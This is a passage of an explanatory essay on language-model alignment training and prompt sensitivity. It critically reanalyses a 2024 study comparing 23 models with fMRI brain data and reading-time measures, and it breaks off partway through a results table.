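# Whether explicit prompts help language models infer human intentions, and how alignment training changes prompt sensitivity

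## What is a prompt, what is alignment training, and how is a model compared with a human reader?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the text and computes again. The text it starts from is the prompt. In a chatbot, the prompt contains the user's question and usually standing instructions from the company that runs the service. In an experiment, it may be a single sentence from a story. Researchers also put extra words in front of such a sentence to see what effect they have. An explicit prompt states what to do with the text that follows ("Summarise the following text:"). A noise prompt is a string of random words used as a control.

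In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared 23 models with brain scans. They concluded that explicit prompts help models grasp what a person wants, and that alignment training makes models more sensitive to prompts. To judge either conclusion, readers need some knowledge of how these models come to follow requests and what a comparison with a brain scan measures.

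### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. A model with only this training is called a base model. It may have learned a great deal, but it continues a request as it would any other text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described such a model as trying to "guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

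Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give a clear case. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The request was in French. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories: one about a child curious about the games of the gods, one about a young man's adventure in a distant age, one about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. As a continuation this is quite sensible, since a web page that opens with one writing exercise probably goes on to list others. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after alignment training, began the story, with the frog lost, exhausted and bent on reaching Greece. (The team picked a prompt that would make the point, but did not pick among the outputs.)

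A base model and an aligned model can respond differently even when both know the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which is built on the same base model, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

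Alignment training comes after this first phase and makes a model follow requests and suit human preferences. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example requests paired with good responses. When the examples are instructions, researchers call it instruction tuning. A typical example has an instruction ("write a short paragraph about the given topic"), an input ("the importance of renewable energy") and the paragraph itself. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the data is different and only the response tokens count, so the training does not teach it to predict what users will ask. The examples also come in a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These markers give a tuned model a signal that a response is due, which web text lacks. An experimenter who gives the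 model a sentence without them is using it outside the format of its later training.

Preference training comes next, using judgements about which of several responses is better. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, used in SFT, and ranked outputs for another 33,000. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response a person would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to push InstructGPT towards responses that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same result with fewer parts, by adjusting the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. According to Lambert, SFT works token by token towards one particular answer, while preference training works on whole responses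 and includes examples of what to avoid.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples. By this measure, a well-built prompt can give a base model some of the benefit of alignment training, but not most of it.

Alignment training has since expanded to include, by Lambert's account of 2026 practice, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and a final stage in which one model learns from several specialist models. The models in the 2024 brain study predate most of that. People also disagree about how deep alignment training goes. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original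 training. Lambert accepts something like this for light recipes but rejects the view that alignment training only changes style, and notes that its share of computing power has been rising. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor hours as the first phase. The disagreement matters for comparisons with human readers because, if OpenAI's description is right, alignment training should greatly change what a model does with a request but change little in how it represents an ordinary sentence.

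### Rewording a request and changing it

A model can be sensitive to prompts in two ways, one undesirable and one desirable. Wording sensitivity is how much a model's behaviour changes when a person rephrases a request but keeps its meaning. For example, "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is eating after 10pm bad for you?" should get the same answer. Meaning sensitivity is how much a model's behaviour changes, in the right direction, when the request itself changes. Replacing "after" with "before" in the first question changes only one word, but the new question needs a different answer.

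Wording sensitivity is usually a fault, because users cannot know which of several equivalent phrasings will work, and a system that answers each one differently is hard to trust. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews the evidence that the problem is common, including a finding that separators, capitals and spacing alone can move accuracy by up to 76 points. Wording sensitivity can be appropriate when the phrasing carries information. For example, a question in a child's words may deserve an answer in a child's words. Meaning sensitivity is a requirement, because a program that produces the same output for "translate this" and "summarise this" is not following instructions.

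This distinction predates today's chatbots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of tests for language software, including invariance tests, where changing the input should not change the output, and directional tests, where it should change the output in a specified way. The question about eating after 10pm comes from this paper, which tested two classifiers that judge whether two questions ask the same thing. The one based on a model called BERT failed to recognise a paraphrase as a duplicate 69% of the time. When two questions differed only in "before" and "after", it wrongly treated them as duplicates 98% of the time. So a program can be too sensitive to wording and not sensitive enough to meaning at the same time, and a single score for "prompt sensitivity" would hide this.

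A low score for wording sensitivity can also mislead on its own. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes an earlier test of robot-control models in which neither paraphrased nor nonsensical instructions reduced accuracy, because the robot carried out the same memorised movement whatever the words were. Only a test that also changes the meaning can distinguish a model that handles paraphrases consistently from one that ignores the instructions, so some test sets now contain both kinds of edit. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes one that pairs political statements from voting-advice websites with paraphrases, negations and opposites. For models that match images with captions, *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) separately measures how far the match score changes under paraphrase and how often it drops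 when the caption becomes false.

### What "understanding intention" can mean

User intent is what the person wants done, including what the prompt leaves unsaid. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke to Axios about intentions "stated and unstated". The two kinds require quite different things of a model.

Recognising the stated task means doing what the words ask for, such as writing a story in French when the request is for one. Tests of meaning sensitivity examine this directly. An experimenter changes the instruction and checks whether the output changes to match.

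Inferring unstated wishes is harder to do and to test, because nobody has written down the right answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" The model wrote a paragraph of theories about why this might help and noted that hard scientific evidence was lacking. It did the stated task, which was to explain, but almost anyone who asked that question in earnest would want to hear that the premise is false. Preference training should help, since people reward responses that suit them, but it does so indirectly. The contractors who judged the responses could not see the setting in which a prompt arose, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They were judging what someone would probably want from such a prompt rather than what the particular user wanted.

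In a third, much looser sense, a model "understands" if it processes text as a human does. Brain scans and reading times bear on this sense, which is separate from the other two. People in a scanner mostly read sentences that contain no requests. If a model's representations of those sentences resemble the readers' brain activity, the sentences relate to one another in similar ways inside both systems, but this doesn't show whether the model can recognise a request. A base model might score well on such a comparison and still respond to a request for a frog story with three more requests. In principle, a program could also carry out every request faultlessly by means quite unlike a brain's.

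### Comparing a model with brain activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow that accompany nerve cell activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, so a person's response to a sentence is recorded as a list of numbers, one for each voxel. The experiments involve few people. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets. In the one that Ren and colleagues also used, nine people read 384 sentences and six people read 243, with each sentence shown for four seconds. In another, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, shown one word every half second.

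A language model also turns each sentence into lists of numbers, one at each layer, called its internal representations. Brain similarity is how closely these representations match recorded brain activity for the same text. Papers often call this "brain alignment", but it is unrelated to alignment training. The comparison is difficult because no unit in the model corresponds to a given voxel.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the difficulty by comparing relations between sentences. It asks whether the same pairs of sentences are alike or different in the two systems. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the procedure. Take the brain's response patterns to sentences i and j, written h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub>, and compute their dissimilarity as 1 minus the correlation between them:

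$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(h_i, h_j)$$

The result is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together perfectly, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones. Doing this for every pair gives a table of dissimilarities. The model's representations of the same sentences give a second table, and the correlation between the two tables is the RSA score.

Suppose sentence A is "The dog chased the cat", B is "The puppy ran after the kitten" and C is "The bank raised its interest rate". The figures in this example are invented.

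| Pair | Dissimilarity in the brain | Dissimilarity in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The brain column averages 0.633 and the model column 0.6. Subtracting each column's average from its entries, multiplying the two results in each row and adding the products gives 0.19. The squared differences from the average sum to 0.287 for the brain and 0.14 for the model. The correlation is therefore 0.19 divided by the square root of 0.287 × 0.14, or about 0.95. In both systems, the two animal sentences are close together and the bank sentence is far from both.

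The score depends on the pattern of dissimilarities, not their overall level, so a prompt that raised every figure in the model column by 0.1 would leave it unchanged. The score also varies with the kind of correlation used. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because the scanner may stretch some differences and compress others. With Spearman's rank correlation, the score here falls from 0.95 to 0.5, because A and C are the furthest apart in the brain column, while B and C are the furthest apart in the model column. Three pairs are far too few for a serious test, whereas 384 sentences give 73,536 pairs.

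An encoding model instead uses regression to learn a mapping from the language model's internal representations to brain activity. Aw and colleagues fit the regression on part of the fMRI data, use it to predict responses in the held-out part, and score it by the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Holding data back is essential because a regression with thousands of inputs can fit noise. They repeat the procedure for every layer of the language model and keep the best result. Because the regression can weight some features heavily and ignore others, a high score shows that information about the brain's response can be extracted from the representations. RSA in its basic form does not reweight features and tests whether the representations as a whole are arranged as they are in the brain, so a model can score well on one measure and less well on the other.

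Neither kind of score can be expected to reach 1, because scanners are noisy, attention wanders, and brains differ. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get on such noisy data. For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate it from the agreement between participants. Correlating each person's table with the average of everyone else's gives a lower bound. Including that person in the average gives an upper bound, since the person's own noise then counts as agreement. Aw and colleagues describe measuring the same participant twice and checking how well the two recordings match. A raw score means little without the ceiling, since 0.27 would be excellent if the ceiling were 0.3 but poor if it were 0.9.

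A score reliably above zero does not mean much either. Nili and colleagues call it a very low bar, because many quite different models will explain some of the brain data. A difference in scores between two models, or between one model with and without a prompt, is more informative.

### Comparing a model with reading times

When people read, their eyes rest on a word, jump to another and sometimes go back. Each rest is called a fixation, and an eye-tracking camera records where it falls and how long it lasts. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) distinguishes three measures based on fixations. First-fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on a word. Gaze duration adds any further fixations before the eyes leave the word, and total reading time also includes later returns. For one group of 30 people reading Chinese, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*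 (2026) gives averages of 207, 221 and 282 milliseconds, respectively. Total reading time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 196 milliseconds. Self-paced reading is a cheaper method that needs no camera. The reader presses a key to bring up each word, and a computer times the presses.

Comparing a model with such data calls for one number per word, and the usual choice is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word in its context:

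$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word rises with its surprisal. The theory concerns the reader's own expectations, which nobody can observe, so researchers use language models to estimate them, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains. Testing the theory also requires an assumption about how surprisal translates into reading time. The most common assumption is that each extra bit adds the same amount of time.

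Long words and rare words take longer to read in any context. Rare words also tend to have high surprisal, so a plain correlation between surprisal and reading time would overstate how well the model matches human readers. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, therefore fit two regressions. The first predicts a word's reading time from the length and frequency of that word and the two before it, because difficulty with one word often slows the reader on the next. The second adds the surprisal of the same three words. The model's score is how much better the second regression fits the data.

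Surprisal can predict reading times well across ordinary prose and still fail on particular sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes a stricter test, which fits the relation between surprisal and reading time on ordinary sentences and then uses it to predict how much readers slow down on garden-path sentences. These sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", lead the reader to an analysis that later words show to be wrong. If surprisal fully explained reading difficulty, the relation should predict this slowdown too.

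A word's surprisal depends on everything before it, so adding a prompt before a text changes the surprisal of the words in that text, even though a human reader would see the same text. Alignment training also changes surprisal, sometimes in ways that have little to do with reading. For example, Kuribayashi and colleagues left out the first word of every sentence, partly because tuned models tend to assign high probability to a conversational opening there, such as "Sure".

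## Where does the claim that explicit prompts convey human intentions come from, and do its data support it?

The claim comes from Ren and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in January 2025 at COLING, a conference on computational linguistics. They measured brain similarity, which rose by about 0.01 on average when they put a five-word request in front of each sentence. All 23 models show the rise, so it is probably not an accident, but its cause is much less clear. None of the experiments required a model to work out what anybody wanted, and the rise does not show that explicit prompts convey human intentions.

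### The experiment

Pereira, Lou and colleagues originally collected the brain scans for *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (2018), in which they set out to build a program that could identify from a scan what a sentence was about. Their 627 sentences came from 168 short passages. Most passages gave basic facts in the style of Wikipedia, on topics such as a clarinet or a bone fracture, while 24 were narratives in the first or third person. The team asked participants to read attentively and showed them each sentence three times. Ren and colleagues used data from the five people who took part in every experiment, four native English speakers and one bilingual.

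For each reader, they picked 1,000 voxels at random. By Pereira's count, a reader's grey matter fills about 50,000 voxels, of which about 4,670 belong to the language network, the areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. A random thousand would include fewer than a hundred voxels from this network. The others can still be useful, because Pereira and colleagues found that the voxels most informative about meaning were spread across the brain, with only 21% in the language network. But their decoder used the 5,000 most informative voxels, and Aw and colleagues use only the language network when they work with the same data. Random voxels probably add a good deal of noise. They also include visual areas, where a sentence's appearance may matter more than its meaning.

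The models belong to the Amber, LLaMA, LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Mistral-7B families. Nine are base models. Seven have had only SFT, including several versions of Vicuna, which is LLaMA or LLaMA2 trained further on conversations that users shared online. The other seven have had preference training as well, such as LLaMA2-chat and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral-7B. Ren and colleagues represented each sentence by averaging the last layer's vectors for its tokens. The last layer is probably not the best choice, since intermediate layers did better in *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025), a comparison of 14 open models. The last layer is also the closest to the model's choice of the next token, so a prompt that affects what the model would write next could well have a larger effect there than in other layers.

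The team made the comparison with RSA, separately for each reader. They did not subtract the correlations from 1 to turn them into dissimilarities, which is harmless as long as both tables omit this step. Their formula shows the full square table, including the diagonal, where each sentence is compared with itself and the correlation is 1 in both systems. If they included those 627 entries, every score is somewhat too high.

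The prompt experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model received the sentence alone. In the second, the sentence came after "Please complete the following text:". In the third, it came after a noise prompt of five English words, though the printed example, "Harmony illuminate umbrella freedom.", has four. The brain data were identical in all three conditions because the readers never saw a prompt.

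### What happened to the scores

The explicit prompt generally gave the highest score. The other two conditions were close, with most models scoring slightly higher without a prompt than with the noise prompt. Ren and colleagues infer that explicit prompts make models more consistent with human language processing and that nonsense may weaken the match. They show the noise results only in a graph, without numbers, so readers cannot recompute the contrast between the explicit and noise prompts, which is the more informative one.

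An appendix lists how much each model's score rose with the explicit prompt compared with no prompt. The gains range from 0.0014 for LLaMA3-8B to 0.0351 for LLaMA3-70B-chat and average 0.0117, while the scores are mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. In the first version of the paper, which covered 16 models, the scores for the four native speakers were 0.2119 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.2259 for LLaMA2-13B, and 0.2590 for the chat version of LLaMA2-13B. The average gain from the prompt is therefore a little smaller than the gain from nearly doubling the size of LLaMA2, and about a third of the gain from alignment training on the 13B model.

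In that version, every preference-trained model scored higher than its base model, and so did every SFT model except Mistral-7B-sft-alpha, which scored below Mistral-7B among the native speakers. The team attributed this to the quality of the training data, since the related Mistral-7B-sft-beta did better after training on a cleaned set about a seventh of the size.

The final paper's discussion of Mistral-7B and its SFT version gives Mistral-7B a score of 0.2573, but the paper's table has 0.2533. The wrong figure appears to be the score of Mistral-7B-sft-beta, since averaging the first version's scores over the five readers gives 0.2533 for Mistral-7B, 0.2573 for sft-beta and 0.2481 for sft-alpha. The error makes the drop from Mistral-7B to sft-alpha look like 0.0092 instead of 0.0052. It does not affect the prompt results, but an error of 0.004 is not small next to gains of 0.01.

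### Which models gained most from the prompt

The appendix lists the gains model by model. Rearranged so that each base model stands beside its descendants, they look like this:

| Family and size | Base model | SFT only | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber 7B | 0.0121 | 0.0077 | 0.0174 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.0088 | 0.0153 | none |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.0061 | 0.0051 | 0.0086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0089 | 0.0107 and 0.0096 | 0.0106 |
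| LLaMA3 8B | 0.0014 | none | 0.0168 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.0072 | 0.0071 | none |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.0086 | 0.0075 | 0.0091 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 0.0108 | none | 0.0204 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 0.0241 | none | 0.0351 |
| Average over models | 0.0098 | 0.0090 | 0.0169 |

The 14 aligned models gained 0.0129 on average, against 0.0098 for the base models, which fits the claim that alignment training makes models more sensitive to prompts. But only three of the seven SFT models gained more than their own base model, and the average difference across all seven was 0.0003. All seven preference-trained models gained more than their base model, by 0.0066 on average. So if there is an effect here, it is specific to models that have had preference training and shouldn't be attributed to alignment training in general.

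That result fits poorly with Ren and colleagues' explanation that such training brings models closer to human intentions and so makes them more responsive to instructions. SFT is the stage that most directly teaches a model what a request looks like and what should follow it. The SFT models in the table learned from very large numbers of conversations, most of which presumably contain requests. If the gain reflected an ability to recognise requests, we would expect it to appear already at this stage.

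Even the result for preference training is weaker than seven out of seven suggests. The seven comparisons are not independent, because five of the models are chat versions from Meta and the team scored all seven against the same five brains. The 1 in 128 chance that seven fair coin tosses would all match the prediction therefore doesn't apply. The differences also vary widely. For example, the difference is 0.0005 for LLaMA2-13B and 0.0154 for LLaMA3-8B, where it is large mostly because the base model hardly gained anything. Where the table lets us compare a model with SFT to its successor with added preference training, the gain rises a lot for Amber (0.0077 to 0.0174) and very little for Mistral (0.0096 to 0.0106).

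Model size also complicates the averages. The base model LLaMA3-70B gained 0.0241, more than six of the seven preference-trained models did. The base and preference-trained groups each include two 70B models, while the SFT-only group has none. Without the 70B models, the average gain is 0.0076 for base models, 0.0090 for SFT-only models and 0.0125 for preference-trained models, which still lead but by a smaller margin.

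In the first version, Ren and colleagues reported the four native speakers and the one bilingual reader separately, and found the larger gain for aligned models only among the native speakers. The final version averages over all five readers, which hides this difference. The bilingual reader is a weak counterexample, but four native speakers are also a small sample for a general claim about training.

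The word "sensitive" is also a problem. The appendix measures how much one particular prompt raises brain similarity. It doesn't measure sensitivity to wording or meaning, because the team neither rephrased the request nor replaced it with another. Nor does it measure sensitivity to prefixes in general, because it doesn't break down the noise results by training stage. A model that responded strongly to every prefix, sensible or not, could show a small gain in this table.

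### Whether a gain of 0.01 could be noise

In the final version, the brain-similarity scores have standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.017, and only four of the 23 gains exceed 0.017. Concluding from this that the prompt effect is indistinguishable from noise would be wrong, or at least premature.

People differ in how well their scans match any model, because some lie stiller, pay closer attention or have a clearer signal. These differences affect a reader's score both with and without the prompt, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other to find the gain. How much the gain varies from reader to reader does matter. In an invented example, five readers gain 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. The average is 0.010, and the effect is plainly consistent, however far apart the readers' overall scores are. If they instead gain 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02, the average is still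 0.010, but two of the five scores went down, and another five readers might well show no gain. A paired test gives a t-statistic of about 14 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

Ren and colleagues don't report a paired test, a p-value for the prompt effect, or each reader's gain, so we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. The claim about alignment training would need a separate test of whether each reader's score gains more with the aligned model than with the base model. Having only five readers would limit either test. Even if all five showed the effect, an exact test that randomly flips the signs of the gains could not give a two-sided p-value below 1/16. Resampling the sentences could help if the test treats the sentence as the unit. The 627 sentences form 196,251 pairs, but each sentence appears in 626 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make almost any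 effect look significant.

It is also unclear what the printed standard deviations describe. They don't seem to be the spread across the five readers, because in the first version the bilingual reader scored 0.2933 on Mistral-7B while the other four averaged 0.2433, and that gap alone implies a standard deviation of at least 0.02 across the five. The figures may be standard errors, or they may come from repeated draws of voxels. The gap between the bilingual reader and the rest is also about four times the average effect of the prompt.

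The best evidence for a real effect is that the gain is positive in all 23 models. However, every model was tested with the same prompt, sentences and brain data from five people, so any quirk in these would affect all 23 results. The agreement suggests that the prompt shifts the scores systematically, but it does not help explain why.

### What else the prompt could have changed

Ren and colleagues compared one explicit prompt with strings of random words. The explicit prompt, "Please complete the following text:", expresses an intention, but it is also grammatical, uses common words, ends in a colon and announces that a text is coming. A random string such as "Harmony illuminate umbrella freedom." does none of this. A model trained on ordinary prose may process a sentence less normally after gibberish and more normally after any fluent text. The experiment would need a fluent control that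 asks for nothing, such as "The shop on the corner sells bread.", to separate fluency from intention. It would also need other requests, such as "Please translate the following text:", to show whether the effect is specific to this request. Several paraphrases of the original prompt would show whether the gain depends on its exact wording.

Later work on models that also take in images shows why it is useful to test more than one instruction. *Correlating instruction-tuning (in multimodal models) with vision-language processing (in the brain)* (2025) tested ten and found that not all of them were relevant to brain similarity.

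The request is also odd because it asks the model to complete sentences that are already complete. The team reads the model's internal representations of each sentence without having it generate a completion. The score therefore doesn't take into account whether the model understood the request or would have carried it out.

A more technical question concerns the average. Ren and colleagues describe averaging the vectors of the last layer, but not whether the prompt's own tokens go into that average. If they do, the prompt can change the score without changing how the model represents a single word of the sentence. In models of this kind, a token's vector depends only on the token itself and what precedes it, so a fixed prompt has exactly the same vectors in front of every sentence. Suppose that the prompt has *m* tokens with average vector *p*, and the sentence has *n* tokens with average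 vector *s*. The average over everything is then

$$w\,p + (1-w)\,s, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

The same vector *p* enters every sentence's representation, and it weighs more in short sentences. Take a prompt of five tokens. In a sentence of five tokens it makes up half of the average, and in a sentence of twenty tokens it makes up a fifth. Now take four sentences on four unrelated topics, two of each length, and assume for simplicity that all the average vectors, including the prompt's, are equally long and uncorrelated with one another. Without the prompt, every pair of sentences has a dissimilarity of 1. With the prompt in the average, the dissimilarities become:

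| Pair | Without prompt | With prompt tokens in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Two five-token sentences | 1 | 0.50 |
| A five-token and a twenty-token sentence | 1 | 0.83 |
| Two twenty-token sentences | 1 | 0.94 |

The model's dissimilarities between these sentences now reflect their length, even though it has learned nothing about them. Unlike a uniform shift, this can change the RSA score.

Length probably affects the brain data too. Pereira and colleagues used sentences of five to twenty words and showed each one for four seconds, with those over 50 characters split across two or three lines. Readers of a long sentence had more to look at and less time for each word. If that affects activity in a thousand voxels from all over the brain, a representation that encodes length will match the scans better for reasons unrelated to intentions.

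The noise prompt partly controls for this, since it is about as long as the explicit prompt and would introduce a similar effect of length, yet it slightly lowered the score for most models. But how much a prompt distorts the dissimilarities depends on its vector, and random words will have a different vector from the explicit prompt. If the team also drew new random words for each sentence, the noise prompt would add a different vector to every sentence and make the model's table of dissimilarities noisier, which would by itself lower the score. Leaving the prompt's tokens out of the average would remove these problems, and rerunning the analysis that way would take little effort.

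The input format may also explain why the preference-trained models gain more from prompts. In the condition without a prompt, the model receives the sentence "without any prefixes", which apparently means without the chat template. Adding a polite request before the sentence makes the input slightly more like a chat model's training data. Base models never learned a chat format, so they would gain less from this resemblance. This is speculation, but it predicts the same pattern as the explanation based on intentions, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

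### From brain similarity to human intentions

Even if none of this matters and the explicit prompt does raise brain similarity because of the request it contains, several more things would have to be true to conclude that it helps a model understand what people intend.

A higher score would have to mean that the model processes the sentences more as a human reader does. It does in a limited sense, since the sentences are arranged a little more alike in the two systems. But quite crude methods also capture part of that arrangement. Pereira and colleagues represented each sentence by averaging fixed lists of numbers for its content words, ignoring word order. They then compared the similarities between these averages with the similarities between the averages and what their decoder recovered from the scans. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.32 in one experiment and 0.39 in the other.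 These figures are not comparable with an RSA score, because the decoder had been trained on each reader's scans. Still, they show that a rough representation of what a sentence is about can partly match brain data without any understanding of intentions.

For a closer match with readers' brain activity to be evidence about intentions, that activity would also have to reflect the recognition of an intention, which is doubtful for passages about clarinets. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022) scanned 43 people while they followed stories, dialogues, silent films and an expository text. The researchers located two networks in each person, the language network and another that responds when people think about the beliefs, desires and intentions of others. They measured how closely each person's activity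 rose and fell with everyone else's, as a sign that a network was tracking the material. The second network tracked stories, dialogues and silent films about people's mental states, but only weakly tracked the expository text, which the language network tracked reliably. Most of the sentences that Ren and colleagues used resemble the expository text, so the brain activity they elicit probably reflects language and topic far more than thinking about other people's minds. The 24 narratives may be an exception, but the intentions in those would be the characters'.

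The readers never saw the prompt, so the intention in their brains cannot be the one the prompt expresses, as the claim would require. The experimenters told them to read attentively in a scanner, not to complete a text. Neither the human side nor the model side of the experiment includes a user with a goal. The closest thing to an intention that both sides could share is the writer's aim of informing the reader about clarinets, and that aim is the same whether or not the model gets a prompt.

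Paunov and colleagues mention a related mistake that neuroscientists call reverse inference. It means concluding that a mental process must be occurring because a particular part of the brain is active, when that part may be active for other reasons. The argument from brain similarity to intentions goes further, because it infers a mental process in a model from the model's resemblance to brain activity, when it is not even clear that the process was occurring in the brain.

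One of the team's results also fits poorly with the inference. In the first version, Ren and colleagues compared brain similarity with Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, two rankings of how well models answer users' requests. Models that ranked higher generally had higher brain similarity, but LLaMA2-70B-chat was far ahead of the next model in the rankings and only slightly ahead in brain similarity. The team took this to mean that the model's representations were still some way from the human brain's. It equally means that a model can get much better at serving users without its representations becoming much more brain-like.

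### The best case for the authors' reading

There is a better case for the claim than the paper makes. A chat model could treat a bare sentence as a message to answer or as text to work on, and "Please complete the following text:" makes clear that it is the second. A person in the scanner also treats the sentence as something to read, not a remark to answer. The prompt may therefore put the model in a state closer to the reader's, and preference-trained models would benefit most because they have had the most practice at replying. On this view, the model does infer something about what the person wants, namely how to treat the sentence, and this affects how it represents the words.

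This account fits the order of the three conditions and the pattern across training stages. If it is correct, "Here is a text:" should work about as well as the original prompt, and "Please reply to the following message:" should work worse. If tests confirmed this, they would justify a modest version of the claim, that an explicit prompt helps a model recognise a stated task. They would not show that it helps a model infer wishes the user has left unsaid.

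Later experiments lend some support to the idea that instructions affect brain similarity, but they used other tasks and did not test the claim about intentions. Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, found that task-specific instructions were associated with stronger brain similarity when people watched films. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reviews studies of further training, some of which found a benefit and others little or none.

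*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) provides the most instructive comparison. People in a scanner thought of original uses for everyday objects, and the models received nearly the same instruction. Larger models and more original ones had higher brain similarity in a network involved in creative thought. These relationships disappeared when the team removed the instruction or replaced it with a row of # characters of the same length. They also disappeared with a different fluent instruction, to name an object's typical properties, paired with scans of people doing that task. The content of the instruction did seem to matter here, although average brain similarity was much the same for the two tasks in most of the analyses.

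Ismayilzada and colleagues argue that a model's prompt should match the instruction the people in the scanner received, because the brain activity is a response to that instruction. For Pereira's sentences, that would be something like "Please read the following passage attentively:". The scans are public and the models are open, so anyone could compare this prompt with the original, a few paraphrases and the sentence about the bread shop.

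## Do other experiments find that prompts make a model's processing more human-like?

Results from other experiments are mixed. A prompt about a subject, such as numbers or social life, shifts a model's representations towards the brain regions associated with that subject, but hardly changes the overall match with the brain. In an experiment with films, instructions raised the overall match, though the researchers took their measurements from the model's written answers. A request to complete a sentence, almost the same as the one Ren and colleagues used, usually worsens the match with human reading times.

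### Prompts about a subject

Sourati, Wu and colleagues, in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, tested whether a prompt can make a model's processing more like that of a particular part of the brain. Each of their six prompts tells the model that it is an expert in one domain (the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, social life or abstract ideas) and lists what to focus on. The list for social life includes "emotions, intentions, beliefs, desires", which refers to the intentions of people in the text, not those of the person who wrote the prompt.

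The team calls its three models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B, "base models", but all three had already been through alignment training, so the experiment cannot show how a model without it would respond to the same prompts. The brain data came from three people who each listened to about a hundred spoken stories, 49 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, and ten of Pereira's participants, who read passages one sentence at a time.

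The team matched brain regions to domains using Neurosynth, a database that pools published brain-imaging studies by the terms they mention. Each region consists of the 5,000 voxels most reliably active in studies that mention words such as "navigation" or "theory of mind". For Pereira's data, they instead used five known brain networks and dropped the prompt about numbers because it had no matching network.

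They then fitted an encoding model for each prompt and compared the six. Suppose that the social prompt predicts activity in the social region better than the average of the six prompts by 0.003, and activity in the rest of the brain by 0.001. The difference, 0.002, is its score for that region. The team ranks all six prompts on this score and notes where the matching one comes. If the matching prompts come 1st, 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 2nd and 4th in their six regions, their average rank is 13/6, or about 2.17. Prompts with no connection to the regions would average 3.5. The displacement is the gap between the two:

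$$D = 3.5 - 2.17 = 1.33$$

A displacement of zero means chance, and the maximum, 2.5, means that every region's own prompt ranked first. With Pereira's five networks, the chance rank is 3 and the maximum displacement is 2. Six prompts can be paired with six regions in 720 ways, and the p-value is the share of those pairings that score at least as high as the correct one. A prompt that improved predictions equally everywhere would not raise displacement, because the improvement would be the same inside and outside the region. Displacement is therefore designed to exclude the kind of overall gain that Ren and colleagues measured.

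The team also tested keywords, which were bare lists of each domain's vocabulary without an instruction. The displacements were as follows:

| Brain data | Model | Full prompt | p (full prompt) | Keywords only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, stories | LLaMA | +1.56 | .003 | +0.22 |
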